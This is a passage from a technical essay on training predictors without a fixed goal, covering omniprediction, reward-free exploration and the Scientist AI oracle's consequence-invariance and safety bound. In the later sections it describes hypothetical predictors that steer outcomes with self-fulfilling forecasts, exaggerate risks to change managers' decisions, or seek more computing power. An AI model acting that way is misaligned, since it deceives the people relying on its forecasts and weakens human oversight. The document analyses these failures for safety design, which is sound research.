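For some classes of functions, no choice of data makes finding the best design much easier than learning the whole function. This is because the functions can have narrow spikes, which also make uniform accuracy hard to guarantee. Suppose the seal runs at 104 °C when the rib is inside one 2.5 mm strip and at 110 °C everywhere else. The 100 mm range contains 40 such strips, and 20 simulations can check at most 20 of them, so an engineer who wants the coolest seal can miss the dip as easily as one who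 wants to learn the whole curve.

Bull uses this argument to prove a limit for all strategies, including those that use earlier results to choose each simulation. With $n$ simulations, $d$ design variables and smoothness $\nu$, the best regret that any strategy can guarantee shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\nu/d}$. An evenly spread set of simulations, fixed in advance, achieves this rate, because the surrogate's worst error shrinks at the same rate and the $2e$ bound limits the regret. With 15 design variables, halving the guaranteed regret takes about 33,000 times as many simulations if the smoothness is 1, and eight times as many if it is 5.

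Erich Novak had proved a similar result in 1988. *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (2015) summarises it as showing that approximating a function and finding its minimum have the same worst-case guarantees without noise, and that choosing samples adaptively makes no difference. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (Krieg, 2019) applies related work to functions whose derivatives are bounded up to a fixed order. For these functions, the number of samples needed for either approximation or minimisation grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

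These are worst-case results, and Bull notes that on average a fixed plan is clearly a poor way to optimise. How much focus saves depends on the function. For one design variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a known limit on how fast merit can change, *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) reports a bound on an adaptive search. The number of simulations needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best design is at most proportional to

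$$\int_0^1\frac{dx}{g(x)+\varepsilon},$$

where $g(x)$ is how much worse design $x$ is than the best one. Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the best design is in the middle and $g$ rises steadily on both sides with a slope of 1, the integral is about 12. If almost every design is nearly as good as the best, it is close to 1,000, because a slightly better one could be almost anywhere. For an evenly spaced grid, the guaranteed number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, or 1,000, in both cases. Focus therefore pays when most designs are clearly worse than the best and the results reveal this early.

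Other kinds of structure help without any focus on a goal. Krieg lists functions that are sums of parts with only a few variables each, and functions that depend on a single weighted combination of the inputs. Suppose 15 design variables each add a separate amount to the seal temperature. An engineer can try ten values of each by varying one variable at a time, which takes 136 simulations instead of the $10^{15}$ needed to test every combination. The engineer can use those results to predict the seal temperature for every combination on the grid, whether the goal is a hot seal or a cool one.

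A focused search can also fail on functions that aren't especially difficult. Engineers usually estimate the Gaussian process's settings from the data. Bull proves that with the standard estimates, expected improvement may never find the minimum of some smooth functions. The estimates can make the surrogate assign too little probability to better values in unexplored regions. Bull proposes estimates that avoid this problem, and also proves that running a small share of the simulations at random positions, such as 1% or 10%, brings the search close to the best guaranteed convergence rate.

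## Training one predictor for goals not yet known

According to Premise 4, only a goal can supply the focus a predictor needs. The derivative-trained surrogates that engineers reused for new objectives are evidence against this premise, but the engineers had no guarantee that the surrogates would suit the next objective. Theorists have asked when a predictor trained before anyone has chosen a goal can do as well as one trained for that goal, and how much extra data this takes.

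### One probability for two users

Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a pump's seal will overheat and leak if the pump has no cooling fan. A fan costs \$500 and prevents overheating. A leak would cost a chemical plant \$10,000 and a farm \$2,000, so the plant should fit a fan when the probability is above 5%, and the farm when it is above 25%. If the predictor returns 20%, the average loss without a fan is \$2,000 for the plant and \$400 for the farm, so only the plant should fit one. The developers didn't need to know either leak cost when they trained the predictor.

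This works if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the pumps it gives a 20% chance of overheating do overheat, and likewise for every other probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the standard result that anyone who sees only a calibrated forecast does best by acting as if it were true.

Developers can also repair an uncalibrated predictor without knowing the costs. Suppose it gives three equal groups of pumps a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of overheating, but the observed rates are 5%, 30% and 20%. Pool Adjacent Violators, an old algorithm, replaces each forecast with the observed rate, then averages neighbouring rates that are out of order, which gives 5%, 25% and 25%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that, for every decision in a broad class, the result does nearly as well as the best correction that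 never reverses the forecasts' order.

However, calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose half the pumps go to hot climates, where 38% overheat, and half to cold ones, where 2% do. A predictor that returns 20% for every pump is calibrated, because 20% of all the pumps overheat. Chemical plants that rely on it will fit fans everywhere, at \$500 a pump, and farms that rely on it will fit none and lose an average of \$400 a pump. If the predictor distinguished the climates, both would fit fans only in hot ones, and the average cost per pump would fall to \$350 for chemical plants and \$270 for farms.

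### Multicalibration and omniprediction

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups, such as pumps in hot climates, pumps with thin walls and pumps that carry salt water. The constant forecast of 20% fails this test because 38% of pumps in hot climates overheat. Researchers introduced the idea in 2018 to prevent predictors from treating groups of people unfairly.

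Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, found that it also prepares a predictor for many possible goals. Let $x$ be a pump's features, $f(x)$ the predicted probability of overheating, and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the seal overheats and 0 if not. A user's loss $\ell$ depends on the outcome and the user's action. The predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in some family,

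$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(y, k_\ell(f(x)))\big] \le \min_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb E\big[\ell(y,c(x))\big]+\delta.$$

Here $k_\ell$ turns a probability into an action, as the 5% and 25% thresholds do, and $\delta$ is a small error. The class $\mathcal C$ contains alternative rules that map a pump's features directly to an action. The inequality compares the user with the best of these rules for that loss, so it covers rules that developers trained knowing the goal.

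The theorem of Gopalan and colleagues gives a way to achieve this. It uses the covariance between each rival rule's action and the outcome, measured within groups of pumps that share a forecast. If the size of this covariance averages at most $\alpha$ across the groups for every rule in the class, the predictor is an omnipredictor with $\delta = 2\alpha B$ for every convex loss whose slope is at most $B$. The constant forecast puts all the pumps in one group, where the rule "fit a fan in hot climates" has a covariance of $0.5\times0.38-0.5\times0.20=0.09$. If "no fan" counts as 0 and "fan" as 1, the steepest slope for the chemical plant is \$9,500, the net saving from a fan that prevents a leak. With $\alpha=0.001$, the plant's average cost is within \$19 a pump of the best rule in the class.

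The proof takes a group of pumps with the same forecast and improves the rival step by step:

1. Replace the rival's actions with two averages, one over the pumps that overheat and one over the rest. Because the loss is convex, this can't make the rival worse.
2. Replace the two averages with one. They are nearly equal because the covariance is small, and the limit on the slope means that the change costs little.
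3. The rival now treats every pump in the group alike. But the user already takes the best single action for a group in which that share of pumps overheats, so the rival can't do better.

The theorem doesn't require the class to contain the true relation, so it covers misspecified models, where decision-focused training helped most. For each loss, an omnipredictor still does at least nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if no one specified that loss before training.

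However, the predictor generally has to be more complex than the rules it is compared with. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) worked out how much more complex it must be when those rules are linear. For a yes-or-no outcome and a broad family of losses, one weighted sum of the features is enough if a suitable increasing function then turns it into a probability. For $K$ possible outcomes and $d$ features, the number of weighted sums needed is at most the smaller of $K-1$ and $d$, and in the worst case the predictor needs that many. The number needed therefore depends on the number of outcomes and features but not on the number of goals.

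The amount of data needed is also manageable for a yes-or-no outcome. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) proves that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples for multicalibration and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for omniprediction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes about a million examples for multicalibration and 10,000 for omniprediction. Both numbers grow only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups or rival rules, so developers can include a great many without needing much more data. Noarov and Roth's method always gives identical pumps the same forecast, whereas earlier methods that needed this little data were partly random and could give them different ones.

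Omniprediction doesn't require full multicalibration, so it is easier to achieve. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows this by comparing real outcomes with imaginary ones drawn from the predictor's own probabilities. If the predictor is calibrated, a user who acts on its forecasts has the same average loss on both. If it also satisfies multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, every rival rule has the same average loss on both. The user's action is the best possible on the imaginary outcomes by construction, so no rival can beat it on the real ones.

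These guarantees have limits that matter for design. If no rule in the class uses casting quality, the predictor may also fail to account for it. Gopalan and colleagues also show that multicalibration can fail to produce an omnipredictor when losses are not convex. The guarantee holds only on average, over pumps like those in the training data. This suits a manufacturer who decides about fans for each pump ordered, but in a search that compares 10,000 unusual housings, one large error can still lead to the wrong choice.

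### When many variables could matter

The two users disagreed about costs but cared about the same event, whereas a predictor of the whole pump must also be useful to customers who care about other things. If each customer cares about a single event, such as an overheated seal or a cracked wall, developers can train a separate omnipredictor for each event on the same simulations. The number of simulations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of events, although the predictors together need more capacity.

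Training takes many more examples if losses can depend on any combination of events. Ten possible faults can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination counts as a separate outcome. The method that Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) present in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* needs about $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ examples for $k$ outcomes. With an error of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 examples for three outcomes and 100 billion for ten. They point out that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that works by calibrating the predictor.

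Bateni and colleagues avoid full calibration and need somewhat fewer examples when the losses are smooth and the rivals are linear. They need about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples for two or three outcomes and at most about $\varepsilon^{-(k-1)}$ for a larger number $k$. With ten outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that bound is still about a billion. Under an extra condition on the features, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples are enough for any fixed number of outcomes. It is not known whether they are enough in general for four or more.

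Many engineering outcomes are measurements rather than categories. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) covers losses that depend on $d$ measured quantities and change gradually with each. Its bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with $d$ for arbitrary losses of this kind, but only polynomially for one family of formulas that economists use to describe how people trade off one good against another.

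Decision calibration needs far fewer examples than full calibration because its requirements are weaker. If developers round each of 1,000 temperatures to one of ten levels, the predictor can return $10^{1000}$ different forecasts, and full calibration requires each to be right on average. Decision calibration, which other researchers introduced in 2021, instead groups the forecasts by what a user would do with them, as *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose a customer uses the forecasts to choose one of three service contracts. The forecasts then have to be right on average within each of three groups, one for the pumps that get each contract. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of variables. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), users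 can trust such forecasts in much the same way as fully calibrated ones.

This simple version requires losses that are linear in the predicted quantities, and a temperature limit isn't linear. Developers can add a yes-or-no variable for the limit, as in the earlier stress example, but a wide class of losses may require a huge number $m$ of such variables. Tang and colleagues prove that even checking decision calibration then takes at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ examples if users always take the action that looks best. If users choose with some randomness, favouring actions that look better, the number of examples needed depends on how many actions they have but not on $m$. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) reports that measuring decision calibration can also take time exponential in the number of possible outcomes, even for users with only two actions.

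The dependence on the number of actions may be hard to remove. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) studies sequential forecasts and shows that removing the dependence for high-dimensional outcomes would bring a breakthrough on a long-standing calibration problem. The method in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) works without limiting the number of actions or assuming that users respond smoothly, but it does so by returning to full calibration.

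A design search has many actions because each candidate design counts as one. These results also assume that the user's action doesn't change the predicted outcome. That holds for the service contracts but not for a choice between housings, because the housing affects the temperatures. To cover that choice, the outcome would have to include what would happen with every housing, so ten housings with 1,000 variables each would require predicting 10,000 numbers. The theory therefore gives more support to a predictor that answers questions about given designs than to one that picks the best design from a large set.

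### Exploring before the goal is known

The results so far concern data already collected. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data an agent must collect if it learns its goal only afterwards. Their environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one without collecting more data.

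The agent needs about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if it knows the reward from the start, and at least about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues' algorithm comes close to this lower limit. For small $\varepsilon$, it has the same dependence on $S$ and $A$ but a higher power of $H$. In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as much data as preparing for one. Exploring again for each new reward would use about the same amount of data after 1,000 rewards, so exploring once is better only when there will be many goals.

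The algorithm first learns a policy for reaching each state as often as possible. It then collects data using a random mixture of these policies, estimates the probability of every transition, and plans with the estimates once it is given a reward function. It ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. This is safe because the reward is at most 1 per step, so a state that is almost never reached hardly affects the expected total. But if one of those states is a burst pump, an engineer would have to set $\varepsilon$ very low to make the agent learn about it, and the amount of data needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

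An example with a single action shows where the extra factor of $S$ comes from. Suppose the action can lead to any of 1,000 states, and a goal gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a number of trials sufficient to estimate the action's average value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| What the developers know about the goal | Trials that are enough |
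|---|---|
| The goal itself | 740 |
| A list of 1,000 goals that includes it | 2,100 |
| Nothing | 139,000 |

The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the number of goals on the list, because the same trials can be used for every goal. If the goal could be anything, the developers have to learn the probabilities of all 1,000 states. So at least for a single step, having a list of possible goals gives most of the benefit of knowing the goal.

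Structure in the environment also reduces the number of episodes needed. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies environments in which transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ known features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a figure of about $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for these environments, regardless of the number of states. With 20 features and a million states, $d^3$ is 8,000 while $S^2$ is a trillion. The same paper proposes a simpler method for the general case that directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward.

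### What a general agent has to know

If preparing for every goal requires a model of the whole environment, perhaps an agent that can achieve every goal must already have one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its rules don't change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach state A, then take action B", or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can watch how it responds to different goals can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

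$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. In the earlier control example, a pump running at full speed with a cool seal has a 30% chance of a hot seal an hour later. One goal is to press a green button and then have the seal turn hot at most $k$ times in the next 50 such hours. The other is to press a red button and have it turn hot more than $k$ times. A capable agent will usually choose the goal that is more likely to be met, so the button it presses shows whether the typical count is above or below $k$. As $k$ increases, the agent switches from red to green at about 15, and 15 out of 50 is 30%.

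If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 30%. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the error can be nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of goals without learning about rare failures. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

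*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the whole state. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences. But the goals still have to refer to the true state, because an agent can be optimal for goals that refer only to what it observes without knowing the hidden part of the world.

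Agents with short-term goals don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal concerns only the result of the next action, an agent can behave optimally without anyone being able to infer anything definite about the probabilities from its behaviour. To keep a seal cool for one more hour, an agent only has to know that half speed is safer than full speed, not that the risks are 10% and 30%. Picking a housing from a catalogue is arguably closer to this case than to pursuing a long sequence of subgoals, so the theorem doesn't prove that a good automatic designer must contain a world model.

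For long-term goals, the theorem limits what an agent can gain from focus. A value-equivalent model can leave out whatever the agent's goals don't depend on, but it can leave out less as the range of goals widens. An agent that is ready for any goal needs the same information about transitions as an oracle that predicts them, so it can't save capacity by skipping that information. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for systems with a narrow purpose than for a general-purpose designer.

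The converse doesn't follow, since a table of transition probabilities is a world model but has no goals. Even with an accurate model, acting well requires someone to choose a goal and search for a plan, and the search may take a lot of computation. The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds, so it doesn't show that training for prediction alone would produce an equally good model from limited data. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, and warn that agents trained without an explicit world model may become capable faster than researchers can learn accurate models of complex environments. They suggest extracting the model from such an agent, which is little help to developers who want to avoid building the agent.

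### What developers still have to specify

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the common view that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its intended purpose. The methods in this section require developers to describe a class of purposes, rather than a single one, before training.

| Method | What developers specify | What they can leave open |
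|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | The outcome, the rival rules and a family of losses | Each user's costs |
| Multicalibration | The subgroups | What people will use the forecasts for |
| Decision calibration | The variables, a family of losses and the number of actions | Which user will ask |
| Reward-free exploration | The states, the actions, the length of an episode and the accuracy | The reward |
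| Training on derivatives | The design variables and their ranges | The formula for merit |

None of these specifications favours one outcome over another. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about training, because a class of losses, subgroups or questions can largely take the place of a goal.

How wide a class of goals developers can cover in practice depends on what they leave open. Leaving the losses open adds little difficulty. Adding subgroups doesn't add much either, because the data required grows only with the logarithm of their number. But it can be infeasible to leave open which combinations of 1,000 variables might matter. If the developers never include the seal's temperature among the outcomes, none of these guarantees covers it, however many losses and subgroups they list.

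## Which kinds of focus a non-agentic oracle can accept

Developers can prepare a predictor for a whole class of goals without favouring any outcome. But under premise 5, a system whose focus comes from a goal is goal-directed, so an engineer who put extra weight on the pump's seal would no longer have an oracle. The Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed oracle, is a good test of this premise because its designers have written down what training must avoid.

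### How the Scientist AI works

Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. They plan to make the Scientist AI as intelligent as possible while limiting its affordances and goal-directedness. A pump oracle built this way could give the probability that a housing will leak, but it could not order castings and would not prefer pumps that work.

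Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design formally. Its core is a predictor $Q$ that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a probability that $y$ is true. Training pushes this towards the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset and $P_0$ is a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with shorter descriptions.

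Most text records what somebody claimed, which may be false. The developers therefore rewrite the data so that "the seal withstands 120 °C" becomes "the supplier's 2024 data sheet stated that the seal withstands 120 °C". They leave a statement unattributed only if it is a measurement, proof or computed result, or a hypothesis whose truth the predictor has to estimate. A user who asks about an unattributed statement should get the probability that it is true, not what a supplier would say.

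A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question. Suppose an engineer asks whether a seal will overheat in its first year, and the Explainer proposes "scale will block the cooling channel". If the predictor gives this a 10% chance, and puts the risk of overheating at 55% with a blocked channel and 5% with a clear one, the overall risk is $0.1\times0.55+0.9\times0.05=10\%$. The Explainer already supplies some focus, because it directs computation to what matters for the question.

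### A training process that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong. To train an honest predictor, they require consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

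The formal version uses relabellings of the future. Suppose a fair coin toss next year will decide which of two foundries casts a housing. A relabelling $\sigma$ could swap heads and tails, along with everything that follows from each, while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the relabelled version. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

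$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

for every such relabelling, and each training update must have the same symmetry. Training then cannot favour a predictor because its answers lead to one foundry's future instead of the other's. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry itself.

The paper's example is a number that moves one step up or down each turn. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step becomes the true probability, so a predictor could steer the number without ever being wrong. It could bring the number to 5 from anywhere by forecasting 75% when the number is below 5 and 25% when it is above. But the situation is symmetric between positive and negative numbers, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at 3 has to forecast 25% at −3, which pushes the number away from 5.

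The same predictor could still steer the number towards 0, because the mirror symmetry leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the formal property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule is still open.

### The safety bound

Training on an honest objective could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of this for a harm that developers specify in advance, such as an AI escaping human oversight. The predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of the harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. They count a predictor as dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than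 a set amount, compared with never answering.

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by similar training loss, and the share that is dangerous may differ between groups. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest of these shares times the largest factor by which training can increase it. If that share is one in a trillion and the factor is at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion.

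Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a share of $10^{-20{,}000}$ would make them all. They expect the multiplier to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares this to Go, where random moves would beat a reasonable opponent about once in $10^{200}$ games, and developers get programs that win by rewarding wins.

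The theorem doesn't assume independent errors, but the example shows how much the share of dangerous predictors depends on whether errors are independent. A network that misunderstood one concept, such as emotional dependence, might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors would then be close to the chance of that single misunderstanding. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but argue that it must be rare because it would conflict with everything else the predictor has learned about related statements. Nobody can directly compute the chance of the misunderstanding or the share of dangerous predictors. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any would not prove it.

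The argument also requires that the class of causal models contains a correct one and that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the answers. A guardrail using the exact posterior would also have to be safe over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from each answer being safe on its own. The paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no complete method for it. It leaves out misuse, hostile queries, agents built around the predictor and groups of interacting predictors.

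The safety bound also excludes harm from errors caused by too little data or computation. A predictor that no longer models the seal accurately makes this kind of error, so it could satisfy the bound and still be useless for designing pumps. An oracle may therefore need focus to be accurate.

### Weighting an outcome and weighting a question

The arithmetic supports Fornasiere and colleagues' remark that a classifier with "double the weight on one class" has a preference. Suppose a pump leaks with probability $p$, and training doubles the penalty whenever a pump does leak. Under Brier's rule, the squared-error score for yes-or-no events, a forecast of $q$ has an average penalty of

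$$2p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$q=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The logarithmic score gives the same result. Doubling the weight turns a true risk of 10% into a forecast of about 18%, and multiplying the weight by 500 turns it into 98%. A user who knew about the doubling could recover the true risk $p$ from the forecast $q$, since $p=q/(2-q)$, but anyone who took the forecast literally would overestimate the risk.

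Now suppose the engineer doubles the weight of the question "will this pump leak?", whatever the answer turns out to be. The average penalty is

$$2\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right],$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. The forecast stays at 10%, and it would stay there with 500 times the weight.

Premise 5 therefore fails for this kind of focus. An engineer who multiplies the seal's squared error by 500 has the goal of making a pump that doesn't leak, but uses that goal only to decide which question needs the most accurate answer. The predictor still does best by predicting the seal's behavior accurately, and its training would be the same if another customer wanted the seal to run hot.

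It is easy to weight outcomes by mistake. Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 similar pumps, 100 of which leaked, and counts each leaking pump twice because failures are more informative. The predictor then learns a leak rate of 200 in 1,100, or 18%, instead of 10%. Counting every aluminium pump twice would leave the leak rate among aluminium pumps unchanged. The engineer can safely weight records by anything the predictor sees before it answers, but not by the result. Weighting by the result is mainly a problem for outcomes that the inputs leave uncertain, such as failures caused by variable castings. When the inputs fully determine the result, its probability is 0% or 100%, and reweighting doesn't change it.

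Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow developers to weight questions, as long as relabelling the future doesn't change the weights. In the foundry example, a question about what happens after heads would need the same weight as the matching question about tails. They also require questions about harm to carry a minimum share of the total weight, because otherwise a predictor could underestimate harm without raising its training loss. This limits how much weight developers can give to other questions. If 100 of 1,000 equally weighted questions concern harm, multiplying the weight of one seal question by 500 reduces the harm questions' share from 10% to 6.7%, and multiplying it by 5,000 reduces their share to 1.7%.

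Question weights can still make some answers worse when the predictor's capacity is limited. Suppose a small predictor has to give the same answer to two questions whose true probabilities are 10% and 30%. With equal weights and squared error, it answers 20% to both. With nine times the weight on the first question, it answers 12%, which is more accurate for the first question and less accurate for the second. If the second question is whether the housing will burst, the engineer gets an estimate far below the true 30%. This error comes from the focus, not from a preference in the predictor. A developer who chose the weights to hide the risk of bursting would be abusing the method, and selecting the weights by how well deployed pumps sold would break the rule against selecting for consequences.

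### Six kinds of focus

For six kinds of focus, the table shows whether the honest probability is still the best answer under the training objective, given enough capacity, and whether training remains consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues make the judgements marked "published". Those marked "inferred" follow from their definitions, but they do not draw these conclusions.

| Kind of focus | Is honesty still the best answer? | Does consequence-invariance hold? | Basis |
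|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting questions | Yes | Yes, if relabelling the future leaves the weights unchanged | Published |
| Training on derivatives | Yes, with derivatives of the right quantity | Yes | Inferred |
| Choosing data by information gain | Yes, if the engineer keeps every result | Yes, if the choice happens outside the predictor's training | Rule on fixed data published, the rest inferred |
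| A learned policy for what to think about | Yes, if prediction error alone updates the predictor | Only if the policy's reward is accuracy on fixed data | Condition published for choosing tools, extended here by inference |
| A decision loss on fixed data | Tied with many false answers at best | Not under the plain rule, though the formal test may miss it | Inferred |
| Feedback from deployed answers | Not in general | No | Failure of invariance published, effect on honesty inferred |

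Training on derivatives only adds factual questions, such as how the seal temperature changes when the engineer moves a rib. But derivatives of yes-or-no outcomes can mislead the predictor. The earlier wall, with an average stress of 240 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, had a 16% chance of cracking. If an extra millimetre of thickness lowers the average stress by 1 MPa, the chance falls to 14%. Yet in almost every simulation, a tiny change in thickness doesn't change whether the wall cracks, so the derivative of the recorded outcome is zero. Those zeros would train the predictor to treat thickness as almost irrelevant. Developers should instead use derivatives of the stress itself, or of a probability calculated from many runs.

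Choosing data by information gain doesn't compromise the predictor's honesty, because the engineer picks each housing before seeing its result. Earlier results may influence the choice, as long as they stay in the dataset. Under the same conditions, even choosing by expected improvement, which looks for cool seals, is safe for honesty, though it leaves the predictor less accurate about hot ones. Bengio and colleagues require a fixed dataset within each training run, so a separate program or a person has to choose the new simulations, and the results go into a later run. This is easy with a simulator. With physical tests, the most informative experiment might be to overpressurise a pump until it bursts, so somebody has to check the proposed tests for safety.

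Bengio rules out a similar-looking objective, training the predictor to reduce its prediction errors after deployment. Such a predictor could reduce its errors by influencing engineers to give it more computing power. Bengio excludes this objective even when the predictor only anticipates its effects and never interacts with the world during training.

A policy that learns from rewards what to think about is harder to judge. When a commenter on *More accurate models can be worse* suggested one, its author replied that it might help in practice but would make it harder to prove anything about the system. The Explainer in the Scientist AI has a similar role. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require it to be neutral, because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes.

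That defence works fully only if the predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, so that every line of reasoning gives the same total. Instead of a blocked channel, the Explainer could have proposed a hot summer, with a chance of 20%. If the seal's risk is 30% in a hot summer and 5% in a mild one, the answer is $0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.05$, again 10%. But if the predictor wrongly puts the risk in a mild summer at 2%, reasoning about the weather gives 7.6%, while reasoning about the channel still gives 10%. A policy rewarded for getting housings approved would then learn to bring up the weather, whereas one rewarded for accuracy on past cases would learn to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that chooses which tools to use should count as a success only if it improves the honest training objective.

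### Why a decision loss can reward false probabilities

A decision loss scores a prediction by the consequences of the choice it leads to. The chemical plant in the earlier example should fit a fan when the risk of a leak is above 5%. For a pump with a true risk of 20%, forecasts of 6%, 20% and 99% all lead the plant to fit a fan, so they all have the same, lowest possible loss. Training on this loss therefore doesn't favor the correct forecast over the other two. Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only optimum is the posterior, and a decision loss for one customer doesn't meet that requirement.

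The false forecasts do harm when somebody else uses them. The farm, which loses only \$2,000 from a leak, should fit a fan when the risk is above 25%. If the predictor gives a risk of 99% for the same pump, the farm will spend \$500 to avoid an average loss of \$400.

That example assumes that users respond sensibly to forecasts. If the loss is based on how people actually respond, a false forecast can have a lower loss than an honest one. Suppose the farm's managers ignore any warning below 50%, and a pump has a 30% risk. After an honest forecast they fit no fan and lose \$600 on average. After a forecast of 60% they fit one and spend \$500. Training on this loss would teach the predictor to exaggerate, because exaggeration leads the managers to the option with the lower average cost. Premise 5 is close to true here, because the predictor learns to choose its answers for their effects on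 people's actions.

The training data in this example are fixed, and no deployed answer feeds back into them. The loss still conflicts with the plain version of consequence-invariance, which excludes rewards for predicted or desired effects as well as real ones. However, it may satisfy the formal version, whose relabellings leave the past unchanged, because a loss calculated only from questions about recorded pumps automatically has the required symmetry. A developer who wants an honest oracle therefore needs to check both the symmetry and that the posterior is the only best answer.

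These problems arise when the predictor people consult is trained on a decision loss. An engineer could instead train an honest predictor and then use its probabilities to calculate the decision with the lowest expected loss, so that the decision loss doesn't affect the forecasts. This gives up decision-focused learning's advantage when a model is misspecified. Question weights can recover some of that advantage by giving more weight to pumps whose features put them near a customer's threshold. The omnipredictors in the previous section are another way to keep it, without training on any one customer's loss.

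### What feedback from deployment does to a forecast

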